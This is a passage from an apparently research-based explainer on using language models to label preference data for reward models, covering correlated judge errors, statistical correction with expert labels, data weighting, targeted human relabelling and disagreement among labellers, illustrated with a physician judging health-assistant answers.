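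judges with unrelated errors. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Even a unanimous verdict from all ten had only that much evidence behind it.

The most accurate judges were even less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The figures in the next table are for a general benchmark, except those in the last column.

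| Judges | Average accuracy | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote | Majority vote on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Both frontier groups and the five open models | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

A vote among GPT, Claude and Grok scored only about a point above their average on the general benchmark. Adding weaker but less similar judges made the vote slightly worse on that benchmark but better on safety. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose the voting rule.

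Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern on exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected from random errors. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that language models and cheaper specialised judges agreed with each other more than with human labels, and that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors.

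Shared training data is a likely reason that different labelling models make the same errors. If many web pages still recommend sponging a feverish child with cool water, which doctors now discourage, several models may prefer the answer that repeats this advice. But these studies didn't isolate the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also suggests that LLM judges may read criteria too literally or miss unwritten conventions, and that human disagreement may explain some of the apparent errors.

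### A legal dataset that no lawyer checked

Franzone and colleagues' legal dataset shows that agreement among models can establish little. They started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered each question using six different sets of documents, three of which lacked the passage with the answer. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked whether each of the 2,400 responses attempted an answer. For those that did, it also judged whether the documents supported the answer and whether the answer was correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these marks into 1,220 preference pairs.

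Three other models then marked the same responses. Their marks kept the same preferred answer in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed it in only 15. The remaining 86 pairs presumably became ties.

The high figure comes mostly from easy decisions. In 957 of the pairs, the preference depended on whether a response had attempted an answer, and the new marks preserved 99.8% of these preferences. By subtraction, they preserved only about 62% of the preferences in the other 263 pairs, where the judges had to assess the content of the answers.

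No lawyer checked the labels. The process did draw on legal expertise, because experts had written the questions and the reference answers that the judge models used to assess whether a response was correct and complete. But it didn't test whether an expert would have given the same marks, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models is no substitute for that test. If all the judge models accepted an argument that a criminal lawyer would reject, the pair would still count towards the 91.7%.

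### Labels that vary less than people's

People disagree about close calls, and one person may decide differently on another day, but Banerjee and colleagues found that a labelling model mostly gives the same answer each time. This consistency affects the size of the reward as well as its direction. If the physician would choose one answer 73 times in 100, a score difference of 1 fits her choices. If the labelling model chooses it 97 times in 100, the difference is about 3.5. The reward model then treats a slight preference as a strong one, and the policy may sacrifice other qualities to satisfy it.

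In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to imitate crowdworkers so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (66%), but its labels were much more consistent than theirs. Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models, prompts and examples, and reversed 25% of the labels at random.

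With this variation, the simulation reproduced the over-optimisation seen with human labels and ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people did. With the single GPT-4 annotator, the results differed from the human ones, especially on over-optimisation. A developer who relied on that annotator's more consistent labels could have misjudged when to stop training.

But random reversals don't match where physicians would disagree. If a labelling model always picks the same answer for a given pair, reversing a quarter of its labels at random produces a 75 to 25 split on every kind of pair. That is too much disagreement when one answer recommends an infant overdose that every physician would reject, and too little when the pair would divide physicians evenly.

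Later methods try to estimate the uncertainty instead. *DIAL* (2026) corrects several judges' verdicts for order effects, combines them with a limited number of human comparisons, and carries the uncertainty from both steps into the result. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that estimates each judge's severity and biases along with the quality of the answers. A simpler option is to train on the labelling model's probability instead of its choice, as *Constitutional AI* did. A probability of 0.73 would give the right score difference in the physician's case, but the model may give a probability near 0 or 1 where she is unsure.

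### Giving the model less to decide

Human-labelled examples in the prompt can make the model rely less on its own preferences. They helped slightly in Liu and colleagues' experiments but made Xie and colleagues' judges less accurate. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues searched for examples similar to each new pair.

Another approach chooses the label before the second answer is written. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model write one answer, then told it to write a better or worse version in specified respects, such as accuracy or coverage. Their analysis shows why avoiding wrong labels matters most on clear cases. If the physician would reject an answer 99 times in 100 and the labelling model reverses one verdict in five, labels favouring that answer appear about 21 times as often as in her own data. If she were evenly split, the same error rate would not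 change how often each label appears.

On three datasets, reward models trained on these constructed pairs beat those trained on other kinds of synthetic pairs. The physician could use the method to specify faults that her 500 pairs don't cover, such as a wrong dose for an infant. But the model still determines how the fault appears in the answer, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than the ones a policy makes by itself.

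Li and colleagues also tested ways to correct a judge's bias after the answers have been generated. They used human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 with a revised prompt. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced it to 15.6. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reserved for measuring the bias reduced it to 7.3.

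## Correcting synthetic labels with expert labels held back

A reserved set of trusted labels can correct a result based on synthetic labels even if nobody knows what caused the bias. Suppose the developer has two versions of the health assistant, A and B, and wants to know how often the physician would prefer A. The labelling model compares their answers to 100,000 questions and prefers A's on 62%. The physician then judges a random 500 of these pairs of answers, none of which she labelled for an earlier step. She prefers A's answer in 54% of the 500, while the labelling model prefers it in 60%.

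The model therefore overstates A's share by about 6 points. A method called prediction-powered inference subtracts this error from the result on the large set:

estimate = mean synthetic label on the large set + mean of (expert label − synthetic label) on the small set,

where a label is 1 for A and 0 for B. Here the estimate is 62% + (54% − 60%) = 56%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that it is unbiased however biased the labelling model is, because on average the two synthetic terms cancel out.

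Without the correction, the developer would be confident in a wrong figure. With 100,000 labels, the 95% margin of error on the 62% is only 0.3 points, but that margin accounts only for chance variation, not for the model's bias.

The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the physician and the model disagree. They disagree on 100 of the 500 pairs, or 20%. In 65 of these the model picks A and she picks B, and in the other 35 it is the reverse. The difference between their labels has a variance of 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196, so the standard error is

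√(0.196/500 + 0.236/100,000) = 2.0 percentage points.

The physician's 500 labels alone would give 54% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Without the model, she would need about 630 labels to bring the standard error down to 2.0 points, so the synthetic labels save her about 130 judgements, or $2,600 at $20 each. The first 10,000 synthetic labels provide most of this saving. Adding more makes little difference, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 pairs she labelled.

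If she and the model disagreed on more than about 25% of pairs, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the estimate from her labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates. In the example, the best weights are about 0.6 for the corrected estimate and 0.4 for the estimate from her labels alone. This gives 55.2% with a standard error of 1.8 points, which is as precise as an estimate from about 775 expert labels.

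The 500 pairs must be a random sample of the questions the developer cares about. If the physician picks pairs that interest her, the model's error on them may differ from its error on the rest. The correction also applies only to the overall average. If 25 of the 500 pairs concern infants, a corrected estimate for infants alone would have a standard error of about 9 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. In the example, the model picks A on 87% of the pairs where the physician picks A and 28% of those where she picks B. The model prefers A on 62% of the full set, so if these rates hold there, the physician would prefer A on about 57%. The paper also lets the rates vary between groups of answers, since a labelling model may be reliable on answers about coughs but unreliable on answers about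 doses.

### How much a labelling model can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. For yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method that treats the labelling model as a black box can make n expert labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the expert's labels and the model's. The tuned method comes close to this limit when there are many synthetic labels.

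When the physician and the model each prefer A half the time, ρ² equals (1 − 2e)², the same expression that gave the value of a noisy training label. The next table applies the limit to this case.

| Agreement with the physician | Most that 500 expert labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 68% | 574 |
| 80% | 781 |
| 90% | 1,389 |
| 95% | 2,632 |

Even at 95% agreement, the labelling model makes the physician's labels worth only about five times as many.

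A stricter limit applies when the labelling model agrees with the expert no more often than the system it evaluates succeeds. As long as the model agrees at least half the time, the expert's labels are worth at most twice as many expert labels used alone. Suppose 95% of the health assistant's answers are safe and the labelling model judges safety correctly 95% of the time. The model then makes as many mistakes as there are unsafe answers, so counting its mistakes takes the physician roughly as much work as counting the unsafe answers. If the model flags 80% of the unsafe answers, the physician's labels are worth at most 1.6 times as many used alone.

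This condition doesn't hold in the comparison of A and B, because the labelling model agrees with the physician 80% of the time and A wins only 54% of her verdicts. The general limit still applies and allows an improvement of only about 56%. Dorner and colleagues also extended the stricter limit to more accurate judges. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates can at most quadruple the value of the expert labels.

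High agreement doesn't guarantee that synthetic labels will reduce the number of expert labels needed. If one answer in twenty is unsafe, a model that labels one in twenty "unsafe" at random would agree with the physician 90.5% of the time and get the overall share of unsafe answers right. Its labels would still be useless for the correction, because they are unrelated to which answers are unsafe.

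High agreement also does not guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that a classifier used as a judge can exactly reverse the ranking of better classifiers if they get right every case that the judge gets right. The judge marks a classifier down each time it gets right a case that the judge gets wrong. They illustrated this by using GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on a set of exam questions, to judge Claude and artificially improved versions of Claude. If a health assistant has become more accurate than the labelling model, its score could fall as it improves.

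In their experiments, the possible saving in expert labels stayed below a factor of two on exam questions, except when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its choices helped a little. In earlier work by others, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

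These models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's judges may correlate better with experts. But the formulas are the same for any judge, so a developer can use a small sample of expert labels to calculate the possible saving. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where data is plentiful enough to train a specialised judge. Their results also apply to crowdworkers, so the physician could correct crowdworkers' labels in the same way.

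### Letting trusted pairs set the weights of noisy ones

A corrected average doesn't show which of the 100,000 labels are wrong, and a reward model learns from the individual labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues used a small trusted set to weight each noisy pair in training.

The method has two levels. At the lower level, a reward model trains on the noisy pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by a weight, so a pair with a weight of 0 has no effect. The upper level searches for the weights that give the trained reward model the lowest loss on the trusted pairs. If all the trusted pairs are used at the upper level, the reward model never trains on them directly.

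Driss and colleagues couldn't try every set of weights, so they started with a weight of 1 for every pair and trained for a short stretch, often a tenth of a full run. They calculated how a slight increase in each pair's weight would have changed the loss on the trusted set. They then raised the weights of helpful pairs, lowered those of harmful ones, and continued training. After each full run they kept the weights and trained a new reward model, for up to about 15 runs. In several experiments each update moved every weight by 0.1, so the weight of a pair that looked harmful ten times in a row would drop from 1 to 0.

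Suppose the labelling model prefers the longer of two equally safe answers about a cough. Giving this pair more weight makes the reward model favour length. If the physician's trusted pairs mostly favour short answers, the loss on them rises, so the method reduces the pair's weight. A pair whose preferred answer names a warning sign would probably gain weight. Because the method measures usefulness rather than correctness, a correctly labelled pair about poetry might also lose weight if it does not help the reward model judge health answers.

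The noisy data were 155,577 comparisons by Arena users. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same pairs and, as mentioned earlier, matched the users' votes 68% of the time. There were two trusted sets.

| Trusted set | Pairs for setting weights | Separate test pairs | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,000 | 547 | Arena users, on sophisticated specialist prompts |
| STEM | 6,796 | 6,796 | Annotators with relevant qualifications or experience, or checks of mathematical correctness |

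Most of the reward models were versions of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. An additional 100 trusted pairs determined when to stop training.

Driss and colleagues used the Expert set to test synthetic labels. They compared 45,000 pairs with human labels, 110,000 different pairs with Gemini's labels, and the two together. With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, so adding more than twice as many synthetic labels did not help. With learned weights, the mixture did best, and the synthetic labels alone came much closer to matching the human labels' performance.

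The STEM experiment used only human labels for training. A reward model trained on all 155,577 Arena pairs had a test loss of 0.663 with equal weights and 0.557 with learned weights. A model that gives both answers a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693, so by this measure the equal-weight model was barely better than guessing. It gave the correct answer a typical probability of 52%, compared with 57% for the model with learned weights. Learning the weights improved the model substantially, but it was still far from reliable.

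Driss and colleagues also compared weighting with methods that score each pair's usefulness once and discard the low-scoring pairs. Weighting reached a test loss of 0.578, and the best of the other methods reached 0.619. When the other methods discarded 90% of the pairs, they did much worse than guessing, with losses from 1.02 to 1.76. In the pairs that one of these methods kept, people had preferred the shorter answer 81% of the time, compared with 40% in the full set. Aggressive filtering can apparently create a bias toward shorter answers that the full set didn't have.

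### Whether to train on the trusted pairs or hold them back

The most useful experiment for the physician may be Driss and colleagues' test of how to use a limited number of trusted pairs. They started from 33,000 Arena pairs and added between roughly 1,700 and 6,800 STEM pairs. They compared three uses of the STEM pairs: training on all of them, using all of them to set weights, and holding back 250 to set weights while training on the rest. The third gave the lowest test loss at every budget.

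An even split of 500 expert labels would be the obvious first try, but it would leave far fewer pairs for training than the smallest budget tested. The physician would also need separate labels to check the result.

The weights can overfit a small trusted set, suiting those particular pairs rather than health answers in general. This happened even with the 3,000 Expert pairs. When Driss and colleagues trained on all 155,577 Arena pairs, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones only improved the fit to the trusted set.

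A simpler version should reduce this risk, although it wasn't designed mainly for that. It learns a rule with 4,609 parameters that calculates each pair's weight from a numerical representation of the prompt and answers, instead of learning a separate weight for every pair. The rule did about as well on STEM as separate weights. It also worked on new pairs and on reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer can learn it on a small model and a sample of the data. That helps because learning the weights takes a lot of compute. In one test with 77,000 pairs and the smallest model, it took 58 GPU-hours to outperform methods that need less compute.

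The weights can also be chosen to optimize something other than the loss on individual pairs. When Driss and colleagues set them to reproduce Arena's ranking of language models, the median rank correlation on unseen models rose from 0.83 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Weights set to predict individual choices reached 0.88. The developer could similarly choose weights that reproduce the physician's ranking of several assistants.

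In theory, weighting can remove a systematic error that more labels would not. Driss and colleagues analysed a simplified case, a linear model whose labels are correct on half the data and slightly biased on the rest. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on the trusted examples leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the noisy data grow. Choosing the subset that best fits the trusted examples removes the error in the limit, even with only four trusted examples. But the proof assumes a perfect search over all subsets, which the practical method can't do, and it requires enough correct labels to choose from.

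This last condition matters for the health assistant. Weights can't be negative, so the method can ignore a wrong label but can't reverse it. If the labelling model gets every pair about infants' doses wrong, the method can at best ignore those pairs, which leaves the reward model with no information about infants' doses. If the physician's trusted pairs include none about infants, the method has no basis for reducing the weight of the wrong labels, so the trusted set has to represent the questions the assistant will face.

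Driss and colleagues also haven't shown that weighting can make synthetic labels match expert judgement. In their test of synthetic labels, the trusted labels were the choices of Arena users, since "expert" describes the prompts and not the people who judged them. The trusted labels in their STEM test are closer to a physician's judgement, but the training labels in that test came from humans. The researchers measured loss or ranking and didn't train a policy, so it isn't known whether the weighted reward models would lead to better answers.

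### Sending selected pairs back to a person

Since weighting can't correct a label, the developer may want the physician to relabel some pairs. In the earlier example of a confidence filter, she corrected more than three times as many labels when she judged the discarded pairs as when she judged the kept ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) built a complete procedure on this idea in *RLTHF*.

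They had GPT-4o label every pair from a description of the task and a list of principles, then trained a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they subtracted the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o rejected from its score for the one GPT-4o preferred. A large positive difference means the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label. A difference near or below zero suggests that the label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, or that the reward model learned no clear pattern that covers the pair.

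Xu and colleagues reversed the labels with the most negative differences without human review, because these were very likely to be wrong. They had people label the doubtful pairs next to these. They then trained the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times by default, and on the synthetic labels with clearly positive differences, leaving out many of the pairs in between. They repeated this process over several rounds.

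They tested this on about 161,000 pairs of assistant answers and 93,000 pairs of summaries, using a random quarter of each to choose pairs for human labelling. The human labels amounted to 6% of the assistant pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. For the assistant answers, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o to 89.6%, and for the summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Giving the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only slightly.

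The next table shows how often a policy trained on each set of labels beat the same model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Source of labels | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Reward model trained with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

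Targeted labelling did better than labelling everything by hand. Xu and colleagues think this is because they kept noisy pairs out of the reward model's training data. The method still needed human labels. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy on the assistant answers was about 75% after five rounds without any human labels, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Accuracy was also only 75.8% when the researchers neither added extra copies of the human labels nor left out doubtful pairs.

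Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels in these experiments from existing datasets rather than collecting new ones. They then used a reward model trained on those labels to reverse 25% of them for the assistant answers and 20% for the summaries. They did this to correct annotators' mistakes, and policies trained on the edited labels did improve. But the edited labels partly reflect a reward model's predictions, so another reward model may learn them more easily than people's unedited choices. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how well the method would reproduce a physician's judgements.

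Even six per cent of 161,000 pairs is nearly 10,000 labels, which would take the physician more than four months at five minutes each. The method hasn't been tested with as few as her 500 labels.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) chooses pairs for human labelling by their expected effect on the reward model instead of looking for likely mistakes. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset with both human and synthetic labels for about 10,000 pairs. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform depending on which pairs people labelled, then chose the assignment with the highest predicted performance. The share of human labels varies because the best mixture depends on the dataset. Mixtures did better than either kind of label alone, and prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

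The quality of the answers may matter as well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, kept the third of a dataset in which the answers to each prompt were all good and close in quality. Policies trained on this third often did about as well as policies trained on the full dataset, and sometimes much better. Pairs with one good and one bad answer were usually less useful. This suggests that the physician's time is better spent comparing two plausible answers than comparing a plausible answer with an obviously bad one, although the study used existing labels and didn't test sending pairs to an expert.

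Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send doubtful pairs to a more capable and more expensive language model. Using this model instead of a person saves expert time, but the stronger model may share the labelling model's mistakes.

Like a confidence filter, all these methods can miss a confident error, such as a consistent preference for the wrong infant dose. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues guard against this by having a person check a sample of the easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For the physician's 100,000 pairs, the person would check fewer than 100, perhaps only a handful of them about infants.

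The physician therefore needs to judge some randomly chosen pairs as well as the doubtful ones. In the confidence-filter example, 28% of the labels on discarded pairs were wrong, compared with 20% overall, so a developer who used only her verdicts on the discarded pairs for prediction-powered inference could get the correction badly wrong. Those verdicts belong in the training data, and the developer can use her verdicts on the random pairs to measure how often the labelling model differs from her.

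## Whether an expert can stand in for the average labeller

All these corrections bring the synthetic labels closer to the physician's own judgement, but only verdicts from patients themselves can show whether patients share that judgement.

### What "average labeller" can mean

Suppose the population is adults in one country who ask a chatbot health questions. Their average view of a pair of answers can mean the answer most of them would choose, the one they would rate higher on average, or the one most would choose if they had more time and knowledge.

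Suppose someone asks what to take for a headache. Two answers recommend ibuprofen, but one adds a paragraph for people with kidney disease. Eighty percent of the population would find the paragraph a slight nuisance and rate the shorter answer one point higher out of ten. The other 20% know they have kidney disease and would rate the longer answer eight points higher. Most people prefer the shorter answer, but the longer one's average rating is 0.8 points higher (0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1). If half of the 80% changed their minds on learning that early kidney disease often has no symptoms, 60% would prefer the longer answer.

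The physician would probably choose the longer answer. Patients would also choose it if they knew more, and they favour it on average when their preferences are weighted by strength, but most patients prefer the shorter one. Each meaning of "average labeller" needs its own evidence. Ordinary preference pairs from patients show the majority's choice. To measure strength of feeling, the developer needs ratings. To learn what patients would choose with more knowledge, the developer has to inform them and ask again.

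### The case for letting the expert decide

One argument assumes that an answer's quality is a single quantity that everyone is trying to judge, and that the physician judges it with much less random error than a crowdworker does. If each crowdworker picks the better answer 80% of the time, they need a majority vote of nine to be right 98% of the time. A physician who reaches 98% by herself would agree with that vote on about 96% of pairs, so one label from her could replace nine of theirs.

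Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, built a training method on this view. They assume that every pair has one correct label, which each labeller reports with some probability η. For each label they calculate the chance that it is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)),

where p is the probability that the labeller chose the better answer, according to the model in training. If η is 0.8 but the model gives the choice a probability of only 0.1, w is 0.31, and training pushes the model more towards the opposite choice than towards the labeller's. A labeller's reliability is the average of w over all her labels, and the method updates the reliabilities and the model in turn. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by up to 7 percentage points.

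This gain doesn't prove that every pair has one correct label. If a fifth of the labellers consistently want more detail than the rest, the method will rate them as unreliable and may partly reverse their votes. AlpacaEval uses a single model as judge, so it wouldn't show how the result was worse for those labellers.

The expert may also know what labellers would want if they were better informed. A crowdworker who doesn't know the daily limit for paracetamol might choose an answer that recommends 8 grams. He wants safe advice as much as a physician does, so her label serves his aim better than his own. The developer can test this by telling a sample of crowdworkers the limit and asking them to choose again. If they switch to the physician's choice, her label matched their informed preference. This argument only works where a missing fact explains the disagreement. Someone who prefers short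 answers, for example, would probably still prefer them after learning more medical facts.

### The case against

Labellers may differ because they want different things. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls differences between labellers noise when they come from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experiences.

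*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Labellers favoured different answers on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. These are some of the most common, and one pair could have several.

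| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer that labellers missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than labellers' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text of the answers, without asking the labellers for their reasons or having them judge the pairs again. Someone who picked the longer answer may have firmly preferred detail, or may have chosen on a whim.

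A defender of the expert can argue that even though tastes differ, the assistant still has to send one answer. The position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) compares this with a court, which has to issue one binding ruling but also records the dissenting opinions. When a prompt has two reasonable readings, the assistant can also ask which one the user meant.

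Another objection is that knowing a subject gives no authority over taste or values. The physician knows which dose is dangerous, but she doesn't know better than a patient whether he would rather read 50 words or 350, or how much extra risk he would accept to stay out of hospital. She can reply that her view on wording also draws on years of watching patients misread instructions. A developer can also ask her about accuracy and safety, and ask patients about length and tone. Datasets can record such judgements separately. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's labellers gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

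Experts also disagree with each other, as physicians did when applying HealthBench's criteria. If two physicians would often choose different answers, the 100,000 synthetic labels depend on which of them the developer hired. If their differences are random errors, a second physician's labels will help cancel them out. But if each would stand by her choice, averaging produces a compromise that neither may endorse, and the developer has to say whose standard the assistant follows.

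### Telling error from disagreement

Suppose a crowdworker's label matches the physician's 80% of the time, and two crowdworkers' labels on the same pair match 68% of the time. Either random mistakes or different preferences could explain these rates. If all crowdworkers share the physician's preferences but make a random mistake on 20% of labels, two of them match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If nobody makes mistakes but a steady minority of 20% prefers the other answer on every pair, the probability that two randomly chosen crowdworkers prefer the same answer is also 68%.

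Labels from new people can't separate these explanations. Asking the same people again can.

| | Random error of 20% | Steady minority of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A crowd label matches the physician's | 80% | 80% |
| Two people's labels match | 68% | 68% |
| A person's second label matches the first | 68% | 100% |

If the crowd's disagreement is random error, the developer can use the physician's labels instead, because they reflect the same preferences with less noise. But if a steady minority disagrees, the physician's labels match the majority on every pair and leave out the preferences of one person in five.

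Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that this holds in general. With anonymous choices between two answers, no amount of data shows how much of the disagreement is steady, unless everyone agrees. With repeat labels from the same people, it can be calculated. If a label counts as +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, the steady part τ is the variance between people's average labels, and

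τ = 2 × (D_between − D_within),

where D_between is how often two people disagree and D_within is how often a person disagrees with their own earlier label. In the example, τ is 0 for random error and 0.64 for a steady minority. Most real cases will fall in between. If people repeated their own choices 90% of the time, τ would be 2 × (0.32 − 0.10) = 0.44, and steady differences would explain about two thirds of the disagreement.

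People who have no preference but must choose also look inconsistent, and repeat labels alone can't distinguish them from careless labellers. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting labellers abstain or declare a tie makes this distinction possible. An even split on a pair can come from careless labelling, firm disagreement between two groups or general indifference, and telling all three apart requires both repeat labels and a "no preference" option. Saravanan and colleagues checked the mathematics on simulated data, not real labellers.

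A labeller can also choose consistently because of a mistaken belief. Someone who believes in sponging a feverish child with cool water will always prefer the answer that recommends it. The relabelling test would classify him as part of a minority with different wishes, although he wants the child to get better as much as the physician does. The developer can find such cases by explaining to labellers why doctors now advise against sponging and then asking them again, as in the test of the paracetamol limit.

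Measuring τ for a single pair takes many repeats, but the formula also works for averages over a sample, so relabelling need not be expensive. If 500 pairs each receive two labels from one person and one from somebody else, the developer can estimate how often people disagree with themselves and how often they disagree with each other, with standard errors of about two percentage points. The second labelling should come some time after the first, with the earlier choice hidden, because people may repeat a choice they remember.

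*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check a labeller's consistency without spending their time on repeated comparisons. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If a labeller makes random errors on a share e of comparisons, the three choices form a circle e(1 − e) of the time, or 16% for an error rate of 20%. This is half the rate at which the labeller would contradict an earlier choice if shown the same pair again. A labeller who consistently follows one ranking never produces a circle, whatever the ranking is. But a circle can also appear when someone changes criteria, for example by judging one pair on grammar and the next on fluency.

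If a dataset records who gave each label, patterns across pairs also help distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. Careless labellers disagree with the majority on unrelated pairs, while people who dislike long answers disagree with it on the same pairs. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses these correlations to estimate each labeller's reliability and to find minority groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about labellers' backgrounds to remove noise while preserving systematic disagreement. On simulated data with such disagreement, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes.

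### How often people repeat their own choices

Few preference datasets include repeat labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of the answers drawing on personal details about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

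Random error of 20% would produce the same 68% figure, but this is a coincidence. Participants could also say the answers were about the same, and moving from a slight preference to a tie seems to have counted as a change. Each person judged answers written for them, so the study has no rate of disagreement between people to compare with the 68%. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Still, the study suggests that a good part of the disagreement in datasets of close comparisons comes from unsteady judgements.

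*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each labeller gave to similar prompts and answers in two public datasets. The typical labeller routinely scored similar items 15 or more points apart. The items weren't identical, so some differences may have been deliberate. People were much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. When they rated the same texts again, no rating moved by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

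Inconsistent choices limit how well anyone can stand in for a labeller. If a patient would choose one answer 80% of the time, even a perfect prediction of that preference matches only 80% of the patient's labels. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method called disagreement deconvolution, which accounts for this by comparing a model's output with each person's stable opinion instead of with every label that person gave.

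### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

OpenAI ran an early test of whether one labeller can replace another when it developed InstructGPT in 2022. It divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted about 72% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and about 70% of those made by labellers in the held-out group. The small gap shows that the models hadn't merely learned the habits of particular labellers. But all the labellers had the same employer and instructions, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could stand in for InstructGPT's users, or whether an expert could stand in for the labellers.

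MultiPref allows a more direct comparison because each of its 10,461 pairs has two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the two groups using this dataset.

The two experts who labelled each pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. This seems to include cases where one called a tie and the other chose an answer, so they must have chosen opposite answers less often. Still, half the pairs had no single expert view to copy. Jha doesn't report repeat labels from the same people, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement would remain if the same experts labelled the pairs again.

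Jha compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where both experts agreed with each other and so did both crowdworkers. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On similarly clear items in MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Restricting the comparison to clear pairs matters because, on the full MultiPref dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how Jha broke ties within each group.

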